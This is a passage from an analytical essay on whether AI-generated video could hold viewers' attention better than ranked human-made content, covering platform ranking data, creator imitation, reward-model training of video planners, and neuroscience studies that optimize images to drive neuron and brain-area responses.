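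The gains continued through 2026. In April, Meta said that first-quarter ranking improvements had raised time spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos, by 10% and video watch time on Facebook in the US and Canada by 9%. In July, it said that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits over the year, largely because of better recommendations. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October the company credited third-quarter launches with a further increase of over 4% in Reels time. Part of that increase came from a model that ranks a sequence of Reels together instead of scoring each one separately. A good video may add less to a session if it follows three similar ones, and the calculation above ignores this because it considers one choice at a time.

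Meta reported these figures to investors, so it had an incentive to choose flattering ones. Some of the increase in Reels time may also have replaced time spent elsewhere in the app, although total time per Instagram user reached a record in the third quarter. The number of sessions seems harder to increase than time spent. What Meta called its largest single ranking release for Reels raised Instagram sessions by only 0.15%.

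Some of the improvement also came from having more posts available to recommend. By the first quarter, Meta could index new posts much faster, and same-day posts made up more than 30% of recommended Reels, over twice the share a year earlier. Meta was also using AI to dub videos into viewers' languages "to unlock more inventory", and more than half a billion people a week were watching translated videos on each of Facebook and Instagram. A dubbed video is partly generated, but a person still made the original and a ranking system selected it.

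The figures show that ranking had not reached its limit by the end of 2025, but not where that limit is. The inventory test is therefore harder to pass than a comparison with the feed a platform is serving at the time. If generated clips had kept people watching 10% longer than Instagram's Reels feed did in December 2025, better ranking of existing videos would have matched them within three months.

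Better ranking and more content also reinforce each other. In late 2025, Meta predicted that improvements to its recommendations would become "even more leveraged" as the volume of AI-made content grew. The same pattern follows from the formula *r* · *E(N)*, though the effect is modest. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the product by 0.49 with a million videos and by 0.61 with a billion.

### Creators learn from the ranking

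The discussion so far has assumed a fixed inventory, but creators see which videos do well and make variations on them. Ranking then selects among the new videos, and the cycle repeats. This loop is the main reason to doubt that generation adds anything fundamentally new. Karpathy considers it a very poor optimizer, but it has been running for about twenty years with millions of participants.

In the equation animal breeders use for this kind of process, the next generation's average rises by the selected parents' advantage multiplied by the share of it that their offspring inherit. Suppose creators imitate the top 1% of videos, which average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and their imitations keep half of that advantage. The average new video is then 1.3 standard deviations above the old mean. If the new videos vary as much as the old ones did, the best of a million is 6.2 standard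 deviations above the old mean, slightly higher than the best of a billion from the original distribution. One round of imitation thus raises the best video about as much as having a thousand times more videos to choose from. Breeders got chihuahuas from wolves by selecting over many generations, and after several rounds of imitation, ordinary videos could similarly lie beyond anything in the original collection.

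Real imitation is less efficient, because creators often copy the wrong feature and viewers tire of copies. But some cases of the loop are well documented. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy had its writers draft several headlines for the same story and A/B-tested them for clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these variants and found that in a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. The effect is small, but an editor who sees it repeatedly will learn to write gloomier headlines.

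YouTube lets creators run similar tests on thumbnails. A creator can upload three for one video, and YouTube reports which one earns the largest share of watch time. It uses watch time instead of clicks because a misleading thumbnail can get a click from someone who leaves after five seconds. YouTube made the same choice for its recommendations in 2012, when it began to favour watch time over views, partly to discourage clickbait.

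Creators can adapt to a change in the ranking as well as to their audience. In 2018, Facebook began to give more weight to comments and reshares. According to an internal Facebook report that *The Wall Street Journal* quoted in 2021, one Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

Videos for small children probably come closest to deliberate engineering of attention. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Moonbug, the company behind the nursery-rhyme channel CoComelon, tested episodes on children one at a time. For children over two, it placed a second, smaller screen nearby that showed dull everyday scenes, such as a man pouring coffee. Staff noted each time a child looked away from the episode towards the second screen. Moonbug could then find the moments that lost children's attention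 and change them. These notes are much more detailed than a view count. YouTube gives every creator a cruder version, a graph of how many viewers are still watching at each point in a video.

None of these cases shows that the results pass the natural test, and the reports on Moonbug don't include the data needed to check. The cases do show that people were already making new stimuli, measuring reactions and revising before video generators existed, which makes the creator test hard to pass.

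### What competition for engagement produces

Creators competing for a place in the feed don't always make the videos that would hold viewers longest. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) analysed a game in which creators compete for engagement by investing in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. They found that at equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, the average quality of what people watch can fall when tricks become harder to use.

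A much simpler version shows how this can happen. Suppose competition forces each creator to put 10 units of effort into a video. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort and adds 1 to both engagement and the viewer's benefit. A unit of trickery takes less than 1 unit of effort and also adds 1 to engagement, but it subtracts 1 from the viewer's benefit. A video with no effort behind it has a benefit of 1, and viewers leave if the total benefit is negative.

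Trickery is the cheaper way to raise engagement, so creators use as much as viewers will tolerate. To use more without losing viewers, they have to add quality too. Suppose a creator has a budget of 10 and quality costs 1 per unit. If trickery costs 0.1 per unit, the creator can afford 9.0 units of quality and 10.0 of trickery. At a cost of 0.5, the same budget buys 6.3 units of quality and 7.3 of trickery, and at 0.9 it buys 4.8 and 5.8, because more expensive trickery leaves less money for quality. Creators stop using trickery and buy 10 units of quality only when trickery costs more than quality.

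In this example, tricks cancel out the video's whole benefit, so the viewer gains nothing. If the platform recommended videos at random, creators would have no reason to make an effort, but viewers would still get the basic benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues likewise found that engagement-based ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

They also found that ranking by engagement produces less actual engagement than ranking by quality. The simple version can't reproduce this because all its viewers tolerate the same amount of trickery. Real viewers differ, and a video with enough bait to win the slot may drive some of them away. If the result applies to real platforms, the creator loop has been both slow and partly misdirected. A platform could correct that by changing what it rewards, without generating any videos. A platform that generates its own videos might avoid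 the contest between creators, but if it scores each clip separately by clicks, its generator could learn the same tricks.

Researchers have also modeled how closely creators will cater to individual tastes. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, found that creators specialize when users' tastes differ enough and it is hard to please everyone at once. Otherwise they make similar content for the whole audience. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, added an AI competitor to a similar contest and found that human and AI creators can coexist in a stable equilibrium. Such coexistence would make the creator test difficult to run, because human creators would learn from successful AI videos and the AI would learn from human videos.

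These theoretical results depend on assumptions about what creators want and how burdensome they find effort. They are more useful for explaining why an outcome is possible than for predicting how large it will be.

### What creators cannot do

A creator who publishes one video a week gets about fifty chances a year to learn from the results. Creators as a group learn much faster, because thousands of them try variations on a trend at once and the feed now recommends new work quickly. Hutchinson reports that almost 45% of the Reels Instagram recommended in the third quarter of 2026 were less than a day old. But someone still has to think of each video, film it and edit it. A generator could produce the next version in minutes, and the main delay on a large platform would then be getting enough people to watch it.

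The difficulty of making variants matters at least as much, because few creators have the time or money to remake a video with a single change just to learn what drew the views. Thumbnails are easier to make, but YouTube's test allows only three. If the options' performance were normally distributed and measured perfectly, the best of three would be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100.

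Creators also need an audience large enough to pay for the work. At an assumed $2 per thousand views, a video that costs $500 to make needs 250,000 views to break even, while a generated clip that costs 50 cents needs 250. Generation can therefore serve much smaller groups than a human creator can. But a clip made for one person to watch once would have to cost no more than a fifth of a cent, unless the platform earned more from that person in some other way.

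In Meta's quarterly remarks in July, Zuckerberg told investors that AI would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and creators already post. Personalization matters more than volume here. When the inventory is already large, a billion more clips from the same distribution would hardly make the best one more appealing, but clips made for one viewer could raise the average appeal for that viewer. Creators already do this for a whole audience when they copy what works.

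People also refuse to make some things. A film-maker may find a format boring or degrading, worry about their reputation, or burn out after two hundred similar videos. None of this limits a generator, though its developer may add restrictions. This difference is probably smaller than it looks, because among millions of creators somebody will make almost anything that pays. It matters most for material that would require hurting or humiliating a real person on camera, and for work too repetitive for anyone to keep up, such as making four hundred versions of one scene with slightly different pauses before the punchline.

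## How a generator searches beyond an existing inventory

A video model can produce four hundred versions of a scene overnight, but a developer still needs a way to decide which version to make next. The developer can keep revising the prompts and testing the results on real people, or train the generator using a model that predicts people's reactions. The most direct method is to calculate how each part of a video should change to strengthen the predicted reaction.

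### Searching over prompts with live tests

Karpathy's fallback was to change the generator's instructions and leave its parameters alone. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Meta has used for advertising text.

A person writes a text, and a language model proposes five variants of it. A smaller model, trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests to predict which of two texts will do better, ranks the variants. The language model then receives the ranked list and writes five more variants intended to beat the leader. The smaller model ranks all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer. Many such runs produce a set of texts for a live test. The platform first shows them all equally often, then gives more views to those most likely to be the best, a method called Thompson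 sampling. The test selects one winning text, and neither model's parameters change during the process.

The main experiment compared 10 texts written by people with 40 written by AI. The best AI text got 45.1% more engagement than the best human text, and in two further experiments the lead was 46.7% and 36.2%. The smaller model's top choice finished 43rd out of 50, so its ranking alone would not have identified the winner. But its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human text, so it was accurate enough to use for choosing which texts to test.

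AI texts took all of the first six places, but there were four times as many of them as human texts, so this would have happened about 24% of the time even if they had been no better on average. The size of the lead is harder to explain by luck, especially since it recurred. A proper creator test would have given the human writers forty attempts and access to the rankings too.

Lee and colleagues say that evaluation has become the bottleneck, because variants are cheap to generate but testing each one uses up views. Some developers therefore replace viewers with software. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (2026) describes simulated viewers, each built from 30 comments by a real user, that criticize generated clips. *Evaling Video Slop* (Bril, 2026) describes a small model at the chatbot company Character.AI that scores a 15-second video in about three seconds. It scores qualities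 such as pacing and plausible physics, and an early version gave 9.2 for camera work to a shot in which the camera never moved. Neither system measures how long people would watch.

### Training against a reward model

A prompt search starts over with each new advertisement. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so choices that worked before become its default. The model produces several outputs, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. No viewer has to see these outputs, because the reward model was already trained on earlier viewers' responses.

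Bu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGen*, applied this to video advertisements at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. To collect data, they generated 12 videos for each product and showed them at random, bypassing the usual ranking, until each had at least 1,000 views. The videos with the highest and lowest click rates in each group formed a pair, and a million such pairs trained the reward model. It gives every video a score *r*, and the probability that video A beats video B is

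*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. On new pairs of videos, the reward model identified the one with more clicks 60.85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent errors were probably errors in the data, because click counts vary by chance. If 2% of viewers click, 1,000 views produce about 20 clicks, but chance can easily add or remove four or five.

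The training changed a planner, a model with 8 billion parameters that processes text and video, and left the video generator unchanged. The planner receives the product information and the advertiser's footage, chooses among more than a dozen strategies and writes detailed instructions. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 and its editing software CapCut then carry out these instructions. During training, the planner drafts eight versions for each product. Versions that score above the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely. A second reward model lowers the scores of videos with clickbait or visible defects. After this training, the planner's videos had a click rate 2.72% higher than those it made before.

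Researchers also train video generators with reinforcement learning, but mostly for purposes other than increasing watch time. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes training them to keep motion consistent, obey physics and follow the user's instructions. In principle, a developer could use the same method with a reward model that predicts watch time.

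### Following the gradient of a predicted response

If the model that predicts people's reactions is a neural network, a developer can do what Karpathy described and calculate the best direction of change. Let *θ* be the generator's parameters, *v* the video it makes and *r*(*v*) the predicted response. Then

d*r*/d*θ* = d*r*/d*v* · d*v*/d*θ*.

The first factor on the right is how much the predicted response would change with each pixel, and the second is how much each pixel would change with each parameter. A five-second clip at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second contains about 330 million colour values, so the first factor has about 330 million components. Reinforcement learning gets a single score for the same clip, and a live test needs many viewings to get one. This detail makes the gradient a powerful guide, but it describes the predictor, so it is only as informative about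 viewers as the predictor is.

A developer can use the gradient in two ways. One is to adjust the generator's parameters so that its clips tend to score higher on many prompts. The other is to keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input for one clip. Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, so different starting noise gives a different video. Both methods need a lot of memory because the computer has to trace the effect of a change through every denoising step included in the calculation.

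*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes a video model through a differentiable reward. In one test, the researchers tuned the model on a single prompt for 100 steps. With two existing reward models, the videos changed noticeably in style or became distorted, and still did not match the prompt well. The paper's own method did better, and outperformed the untuned model throughout training. But it is also designed to make videos that look right and fit the prompt.

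To optimize watch time this way, a platform would need a model that predicts watch time from the video itself. Ordinary ranking models are not well suited to this because they rely heavily on the viewer's history and on other people's reactions to the same item, and a new clip has no reactions yet. Bu and colleagues think their reward model is only moderately accurate partly because it lacks data on individual viewers.

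### A penalty for leaving the default

Maximizing a score without restraint can ruin the output, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let *π*₀ be the distribution of clips that the original model produces, and *π* the distribution after training. The objective is to maximize

E[*r*] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

E[*r*] is the average score of the new model's clips. KL is the KL divergence, the average of ln(*π*/*π*₀) over those clips, measured in nats. Suppose one in a thousand of the original model's clips was of a certain kind, and the new model produces only that kind, with the same relative frequencies within it. The divergence is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The number *β* is the penalty, in points of score, for each nat.

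The best distribution is the default one, reweighted by exp(*r*/*β*):

*π*\*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this into the objective, which becomes *β* ln *Z* − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). The first term is the same for every *π*. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when *π* equals *π*\*.

Suppose the original model puts a dog in 1% of its clips, and those clips score one point more than the rest. With *β* at 0.25, each dog clip's weight grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and dogs appear in 36% of clips. With *β* at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and dogs appear in 99.6%. If the penalty is weak, clips with a small advantage in score can therefore fill almost the entire feed.

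Bu and colleagues set *β* to 0.001 in their final stage of training. Taken literally, the formula would then make a video 22,000 times more likely if it scored 0.01 points higher. Their training rescales the scores and changes the planner in small steps, so the trained planner presumably favors higher-scoring videos far less strongly than the formula implies.

### Selection and generation in the same units

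Choosing the best of *N* items also shifts a distribution, so the same unit can measure it. If a fraction *F* of all items score below a given one, that item is *N* · *F*^(*N* − 1) times as likely to be the winner as to be a random draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners. Since ln *F* averages −1/*N* for winners, the divergence is

ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

For a billion items, this is 20.7 − 1, or about 19.7 nats.

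If the scores of a generator's default output follow a bell curve, reweighting that output by exp(*r*/*β*) moves the whole curve upwards without changing its width. Moving it by *k* standard deviations gives a KL divergence of *k*²/2 nats from the default, the smallest divergence that raises the average by that much. The table compares the generator with a ranking system, using the expected appeal of the best item from the earlier calculation.

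| Items to choose from | Divergence in nats | Expected score of the best item | Average score a generator can reach for the same nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 1.4 × 10²² | 50.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The last two columns are almost the same, so selection can produce nearly as large a shift as a generator could with the same number of nats. But selection needs about 2.7 times as many items for each additional nat. A shift of ten standard deviations requires 50 nats, and selection would need an inventory of about 10²² items to match it. Eight billion people each uploading a video every second would take about 55,000 years to make that many.

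A generator could produce an extremely appealing clip without making 10²² clips if appeal breaks down into separate features. Suppose appeal is the sum of a hundred independent, equally weighted features, such as the pace of the first cut or the pitch of a voice. A clip that is ten standard deviations above average overall then needs to be only one standard deviation above average on each feature. About one clip in six reaches that level on any given feature, but a clip almost never reaches it on all hundred by chance. A generator can get all hundred to that level by adjusting them one at a time.

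Moving one feature by one standard deviation would change total appeal by 0.1 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting that takes about 1,600 viewings per version, or 320,000 for a hundred separate tests. If noise in watch times made each effect look a tenth as large, the total would be 32 million viewings, which a big platform could still collect easily. This is the strongest argument for Karpathy's view, but it is much stronger against a fixed inventory than against human creators, who also combine features that worked before and so don't have to wait for a one-in-10²² video either.

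The calculation also assumes that the score accurately measures appeal. If the score's correlation with real appeal were only 0.3, raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise appeal by only three standard deviations, and only if the correlation held that far from the reward model's training data. An equally poor predictor would reduce a ranking system's gains by the same factor, but a ranking system can also use people's past reactions to each video.

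The bell curve may not continue that far, either. Even a perfect record of a billion videos would contain hardly any information about appeal more than six standard deviations above the mean. Engagement also has limits, since nobody can watch more than 100% of a clip without replaying it or use a feed for more than 24 hours a day. If viewers' responses level off at seven standard deviations, further optimization would make the videos stranger but no more compelling.

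### What the generator leaves out

The reweighting formula multiplies default probabilities, so a clip that the original model could never make still has a probability of zero after training, however high its score. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* points out that language models learn to predict frequent continuations, which makes stylistic innovation unlikely. Some systems also choose each word only from the few most probable candidates, which can reduce the probability of an innovative text from low to zero. A planner that writes a video's script could have the same limitation.

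More often, the model could make the clip but almost never does. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. If one clip in a million has a certain style and the model makes eight clips per prompt, the style will turn up about once in 125,000 prompts. Training can still reach it gradually if the intermediate styles also score well, but if they score badly, training will move the model away from them. Following the score's gradient doesn't require a lucky sample, but it has the same difficulty when intermediate styles score badly, because each step depends only on the slope nearby.

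Other things are missing entirely from a video model's training data, such as a viewer's father, last week's joke at school or a dance that became popular after training ended. Developers also filter out some material. A platform can use the prompt to supply part of what is missing, for example by including a photograph of the father. Bu and colleagues similarly give their planner the advertiser's own footage.

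The planner can also retrieve top-performing advertisements and write a script that imitates their narrative patterns. This is a sensible shortcut, but it relies partly on what people had already discovered about effective ads. Similarly, the default output of a video model trained on popular human videos reflects what creators have learned from years of rankings. This gives the model a good starting point but makes it harder to tell what the generator has added.

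*LLMs Generate Kitsch* cites research showing that people like things they can process easily, such as familiar symbols and typical objects. A generator that defaults to conventional output could therefore do very well in a feed by making polished versions of familiar things, though these would not necessarily pass the natural test.

### Recommendation that makes the item

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) separates two uses of the term "generative recommendation." Usually, a model generates the identifier of an existing item and the platform retrieves it, so the platform can still recommend only what is in its inventory. In a newer line of research, the model creates content for the individual user.

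Much of this newer work still consists of prototypes and proposals. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) presents a system that generates images to suit a user's tastes without a prompt. *What Would You Click?* (2026) does the same for video thumbnails by finding a moment in the video that should interest the viewer and editing it with a diffusion model. Its thumbnails got a larger share of clicks in a user study, but the paper leaves testing on a real platform to future work. *NextAds* (2026) proposes video advertisements that the platform would refine from one showing to the next, instead of choosing from a small set of finished ones.

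*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses for advertisements in a service with over 400 million daily users. One model predicts what a viewer would like to see next and expresses it as a short series of codes, some for content and some for style. Each position in the series has 8,192 possible codes, so even four positions allow about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations. No platform has nearly that many videos, so most combinations describe videos that nobody has made.

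Where an ordinary system would retrieve the nearest existing video, Kuaishou's system can turn the codes into a list of shots. AI agents use this list to plan the pictures, sound and effects, then use video models to make them. The agents' main training reward comes from clicks, likes and purchases. Because these are sparse and arrive late, the developers add predictions from the company's ranking models. The training also penalizes low-quality videos and those that stray from the viewer's predicted interests.

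Generating a video takes about three minutes, which is too long to keep a viewer waiting, so the system shows the closest existing video and queues the missing one for generation. The new video is later available to anyone with similar predicted interests. The generator therefore keeps adding videos to the inventory where viewers' predicted interests have no match.

Live tests compared this system with a strong one that only retrieved existing videos, which makes them one of the closest things to an inventory test outside the laboratory. The new system raised advertising revenue by 1.87%. Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to personalized generation, but the new codes raised revenue by 0.90% when the platform used them only to retrieve existing videos. Generation and the training that went with it therefore added only about 1%. Revenue also depends on which products people see and what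 advertisers pay, so it doesn't directly measure how strongly viewers responded.

### Has any platform trained a video generator on watch time?

No platform appears to have said publicly that it trains a video generator on watch time. Kuaishou comes closest, but its rewards train the agents that plan the videos, and those agents use the video models as ready-made tools. Watch time helps train the recommender in the same system. It may also influence the agents indirectly, if the ranking models that help score their work predict watch time. ByteDance's published method also trains a planner, using clicks.

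OpenAI and Meta have said less about how reactions affect generation. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals that may personalize the feed of its video app, which closed in April 2026. It describes them as inputs to ranking and doesn't mention using them to train the video model. In January, Meta told investors that its apps would soon "even generate great personalized content for you". Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) presented its new Muse Image and Muse Video models as a source of such content. It also described a tool that helps advertisers use performance data to decide what to make next. Through this tool, reactions to existing advertisements could influence new ones even if the video model's parameters never changed.

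Companies have little reason to announce that they train a generator to keep people watching, so their silence is only weak evidence that none of them does. The technical obstacles don't look prohibitive. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou already uses watch time as a reward when training a recommender of existing videos. It ranks the time a viewer spent on each video against their times for videos of similar length, so that long videos don't score higher just for being long. Kuaishou also develops Kling, one of the best-known video generators. To train Kling with this reward, Kuaishou would need to predict the reward for clips nobody has watched yet and pay to generate a great many of them.

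## Images optimized to drive brain responses and preferences

Neuroscientists have been running a version of Karpathy's closed loop for years, using brain responses instead of watch time. To learn what each part of the visual system responds to, they generate images that make it respond as strongly as possible. In some experiments, they have also searched for the photographs that produce the strongest response. These comparisons are the most direct laboratory tests of whether generating a stimulus works better than selecting one.

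The researchers use one of two methods. In the first, they show an animal or a person many pictures, record the responses and fit an encoding model, which predicts the response to any picture. They then adjust a new picture by gradient ascent, in small steps that increase the predicted response, until that response stops rising. In the second, they record responses live and use each batch to choose which pictures to vary next.

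An image that an encoding model predicts will activate a brain area may not activate it when people view the image. Even if it does, people may not choose to keep looking. Feeds depend on people continuing to look, but these experiments have measured that less than predicted or actual brain responses.

### Neurons in monkeys

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an encoding model to generate images for neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. MIT News describes their aim as "stretching" a neuron's activity far beyond what natural images usually produce. The resulting images were patterns that did not look like natural objects. According to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells*, these patterns caused more firing than any natural picture at 40 of 59 recording sites, and generally raised firing 39% above the maximum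 for natural pictures. They also outperformed patterns that earlier researchers had designed to excite such neurons. This comparison is a weak version of the creator test, because the earlier researchers had not worked from these monkeys' responses.

However, the generated images were compared with only 640 others. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the V4 recordings, describes these as grey pictures, each showing one of 64 computer-rendered objects against a random natural background. If a site's responses to natural pictures followed a bell curve with a mean one standard deviation above zero, the strongest response among 640 pictures would be about 4.1 standard deviations above zero, and the strongest among a million would be about 5.9, which is 43% higher. Real firing rates may not follow a bell curve, but a 39% lead over 640 pictures doesn't settle the inventory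 test.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used live recordings to search for images that made neurons fire more, without a model of the neuron or a gradient. Their generator, trained on more than a million photographs, turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images. In each experiment, they first showed a monkey 40 grey textures while recording from the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or objects. They kept the ten lists whose images caused the most firing, made 30 new ones by recombining and slightly altering the better lists, and repeated this for up to 250 generations.

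In 24 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the strongest response to an evolved image was significantly greater than the strongest response to a natural one. The natural image produced the significantly stronger response in one experiment, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

The size of the lead varied a lot between monkeys. The table uses figures from *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, an earlier report by Ponce, Xiao and colleagues on 35 experiments. Responses are in spikes per second above the background rate.

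| Monkey | Experiments | Average response, evolved / natural | Maximum response, evolved / natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri | 15 | 90.5 / 45.1 | 279 / 237 |
| Gu | 4 | 26.6 / 21.3 | 122 / 121 |
| Ge | 6 | 19.9 / −2.5 | 157 / 170 |
| B3 | 4 | 45.0 / 5.9 | 213 / 170 |
| Y1 | 6 | 34.0 / 14.5 | 156 / 146 |

Maximum responses are the relevant figures for the inventory test, and they show much less benefit from generation than the averages do. In monkey Ri, the average response to evolved images was twice that to natural ones, but the maximum was only 18% higher. In monkey Ge, evolved images had a far higher average than natural ones but a lower maximum.

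Two of the monkeys also saw more than 2,550 natural images in the same session as the evolved ones. The best evolved image drew 130 spikes per second from Ri's neuron, 25% more than the 104 drawn by the best natural image. At the site in Ge, the best natural image drew 87 spikes per second and the best evolved image drew 84. That natural image showed someone who looked after the animals every day, wearing a protective mask and gown, and the images that evolved for this site looked somewhat like that person. Photographs of familiar people may be difficult for a generator to beat if it has to discover their appearance from neural responses alone.

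Ponce and colleagues also searched much larger collections, of about 60,000 and 100,300 images. They could not show a monkey every image, so they used an image-recognition network to find the ten that most resembled each evolved image. In monkey Ri, the evolved images drew 59 spikes per second on average and their nearest natural matches drew 31. The gap was smaller in the other two monkeys tested, at 39 against 26 in one and 38 against 21 in the other. The search resembles a feed that recommends "more like this", but similarity is a cruder guide than a predicted response, so it could have missed photographs that would have drawn more spikes.

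Researchers can test an artificial neuron on every image in a large inventory. Ponce and colleagues ran their method on 400 units of an image-recognition network, and most of the evolved images excited their unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. One image beat the best photograph by about 36%. The search had tried only 10,000 images per unit. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later compared this method with brute-force search more systematically, again on artificial neurons. A generator can therefore produce an image that excites an artificial neuron more than any image in a large inventory does. The monkey experiments suggest that it can often do the same for a real neuron, but by a modest margin and against a much smaller inventory.

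It is harder to say what a neuron's maximum response means for the animal. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* points out that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. So an image that excites a "face neuron" more than any face does is not necessarily a better face. The effect may also depend on where the image falls on the eye. When Ponce and colleagues moved, resized or rotated the pictures, the neurons' ranking of evolved images changed more than their ranking of natural ones. The monkeys had to keep their eyes still, but people watching a video look around.

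Newer experiments on single neurons don't always include the strongest natural images. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, for example, generated images produced much stronger responses than patches of natural photographs, but the researchers had chosen those patches for how closely they matched a neuron's optimal image pixel by pixel. That comparison helps explain what the neuron detects, but it isn't relevant to the inventory test.

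### Brain areas in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in a person's brain, so most human studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Each point in a scan combines the activity of a very large number of neurons.

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, compared how brain areas respond to the best photographs from an existing collection and to generated images. They trained encoding models on scans of eight people who had each seen at least 9,000 photographs. They averaged the models' predictions to rank 72,000 photographs by the response predicted in a given area, and used the same average to guide an image generator towards pictures with the highest predicted response. They then scanned six new people as they viewed the top 40 photographs and 40 generated images for each of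 three areas, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and written words.

The areas in each category are closely related, so Gu and colleagues also checked how neighbouring areas responded. The table shows the three target areas and every neighbour with a significant difference.

| Brain area | Was it the target? | Which images drew the stronger response? |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area (FFA1) | Yes | No significant difference |
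| Extrastriate body area | Yes | No significant difference |
| Visual word form area (VWFA1) | Yes | Natural |
| Anterior temporal face area | No | Generated |
| Fusiform body area (FBA1) | No | Generated |
| Medial temporal face area | No | Natural |
| Second word form area (VWFA2) | No | Natural |

The generated images did not outperform the best photographs in any brain area that the researchers had optimized them for. They fell short in the word area because their text was illegible. They showed objects that usually carry text, such as watches and bottles, while the best photographs showed things like road signs. A current image generator could produce legible text. The generator was also an old type, BigGAN-deep, and the researchers had set it to favour realism over variety.

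In a second scan, Gu and colleagues personalized the images. They modeled each person's fusiform face area from the first scan, then used the model to select 32 photographs and generate 32 images. Personalized generated images again produced about the same response as personalized photographs in the target area. Their response was stronger in the anterior temporal face area, by about 0.1 on the study's normalized scale, and weaker in another face area, FFA2. Images generated for a participant also produced stronger responses in three later face areas than images generated for other participants. Personalizing photographs brought no significant gain in any area. A generator may therefore benefit more than a ranking system from data about an individual, although in this experiment it did so only outside the target area.

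In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used a newer generator and targeted the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. They started with 65 photographs that should have had almost no effect on it and optimized each one to raise the predicted response. Many of the results were faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths with visible teeth, similar to the YouTube thumbnails that testing is said to have produced.

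Chen and colleagues showed these images to six new people in a scanner, along with the 65 photographs that ranked highest for the amygdala out of 72,000. Responses to the generated images were clearly stronger than responses to the neutral photographs they came from, but did not differ significantly from responses to the top-ranked photographs (*p* = 0.870).

These ties make a large advantage for generated images unlikely in the areas tested, but they do not prove that generated and natural images are equally strong, since each study scanned only six people and fMRI is noisy. The two studies are also not entirely independent, because they come from the same research group and use photographs from the same collection.

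For visual areas, Chen and colleagues compared generated images with the highest-ranked photographs using a second encoding model that had not guided the optimization. The model predicted stronger responses to the generated images for most participants and areas, but the researchers did not test this prediction in a scanner. They did scan people to compare amygdala responses to the two kinds of image, and found no advantage for the generated ones.

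The researchers also found that optimization made the images less varied. Starting from the same 1,000 photographs, they optimized images for six visual areas in each of eight people. In every area, a person's 50 best generated images resembled each other more than that person's 50 best photographs did. In the amygdala experiment, they stopped each run at 95% of the maximum predicted change, partly because later images tended to converge on the same content. If repetition tires viewers, as the short-video data suggest, a feed would also have to give up some of the predicted response to keep its images varied.

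Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used gradient ascent directly on images to target five visual areas, without a generator to keep the images realistic, and then scanned people looking at them. In each of the first two participants, four of the five areas responded more to their own images than to images for other areas, but the difference was significant in only three areas for one person and one area for the other. Images based on the average predictions for four people also drove the intended areas in four other people. The experiment compared the optimized images only with each other, not with photographs, so it shows control over a brain area but doesn't test whether the images are supernormal.

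Generation beat selection for single neurons in monkeys but not for the target areas in people, partly because the human studies had much better natural images to select from. They used a model to rank 72,000 photographs, whereas the monkey studies had only hundreds or a few thousand. Averaging across neurons probably matters too. An odd pattern that excites one neuron may have little effect on its neighbours, while most neurons in a face area respond to an ordinary face. Gu and colleagues also mention that they had to optimize the images before the scan, whereas an experimenter with electrodes can adjust them while recording.

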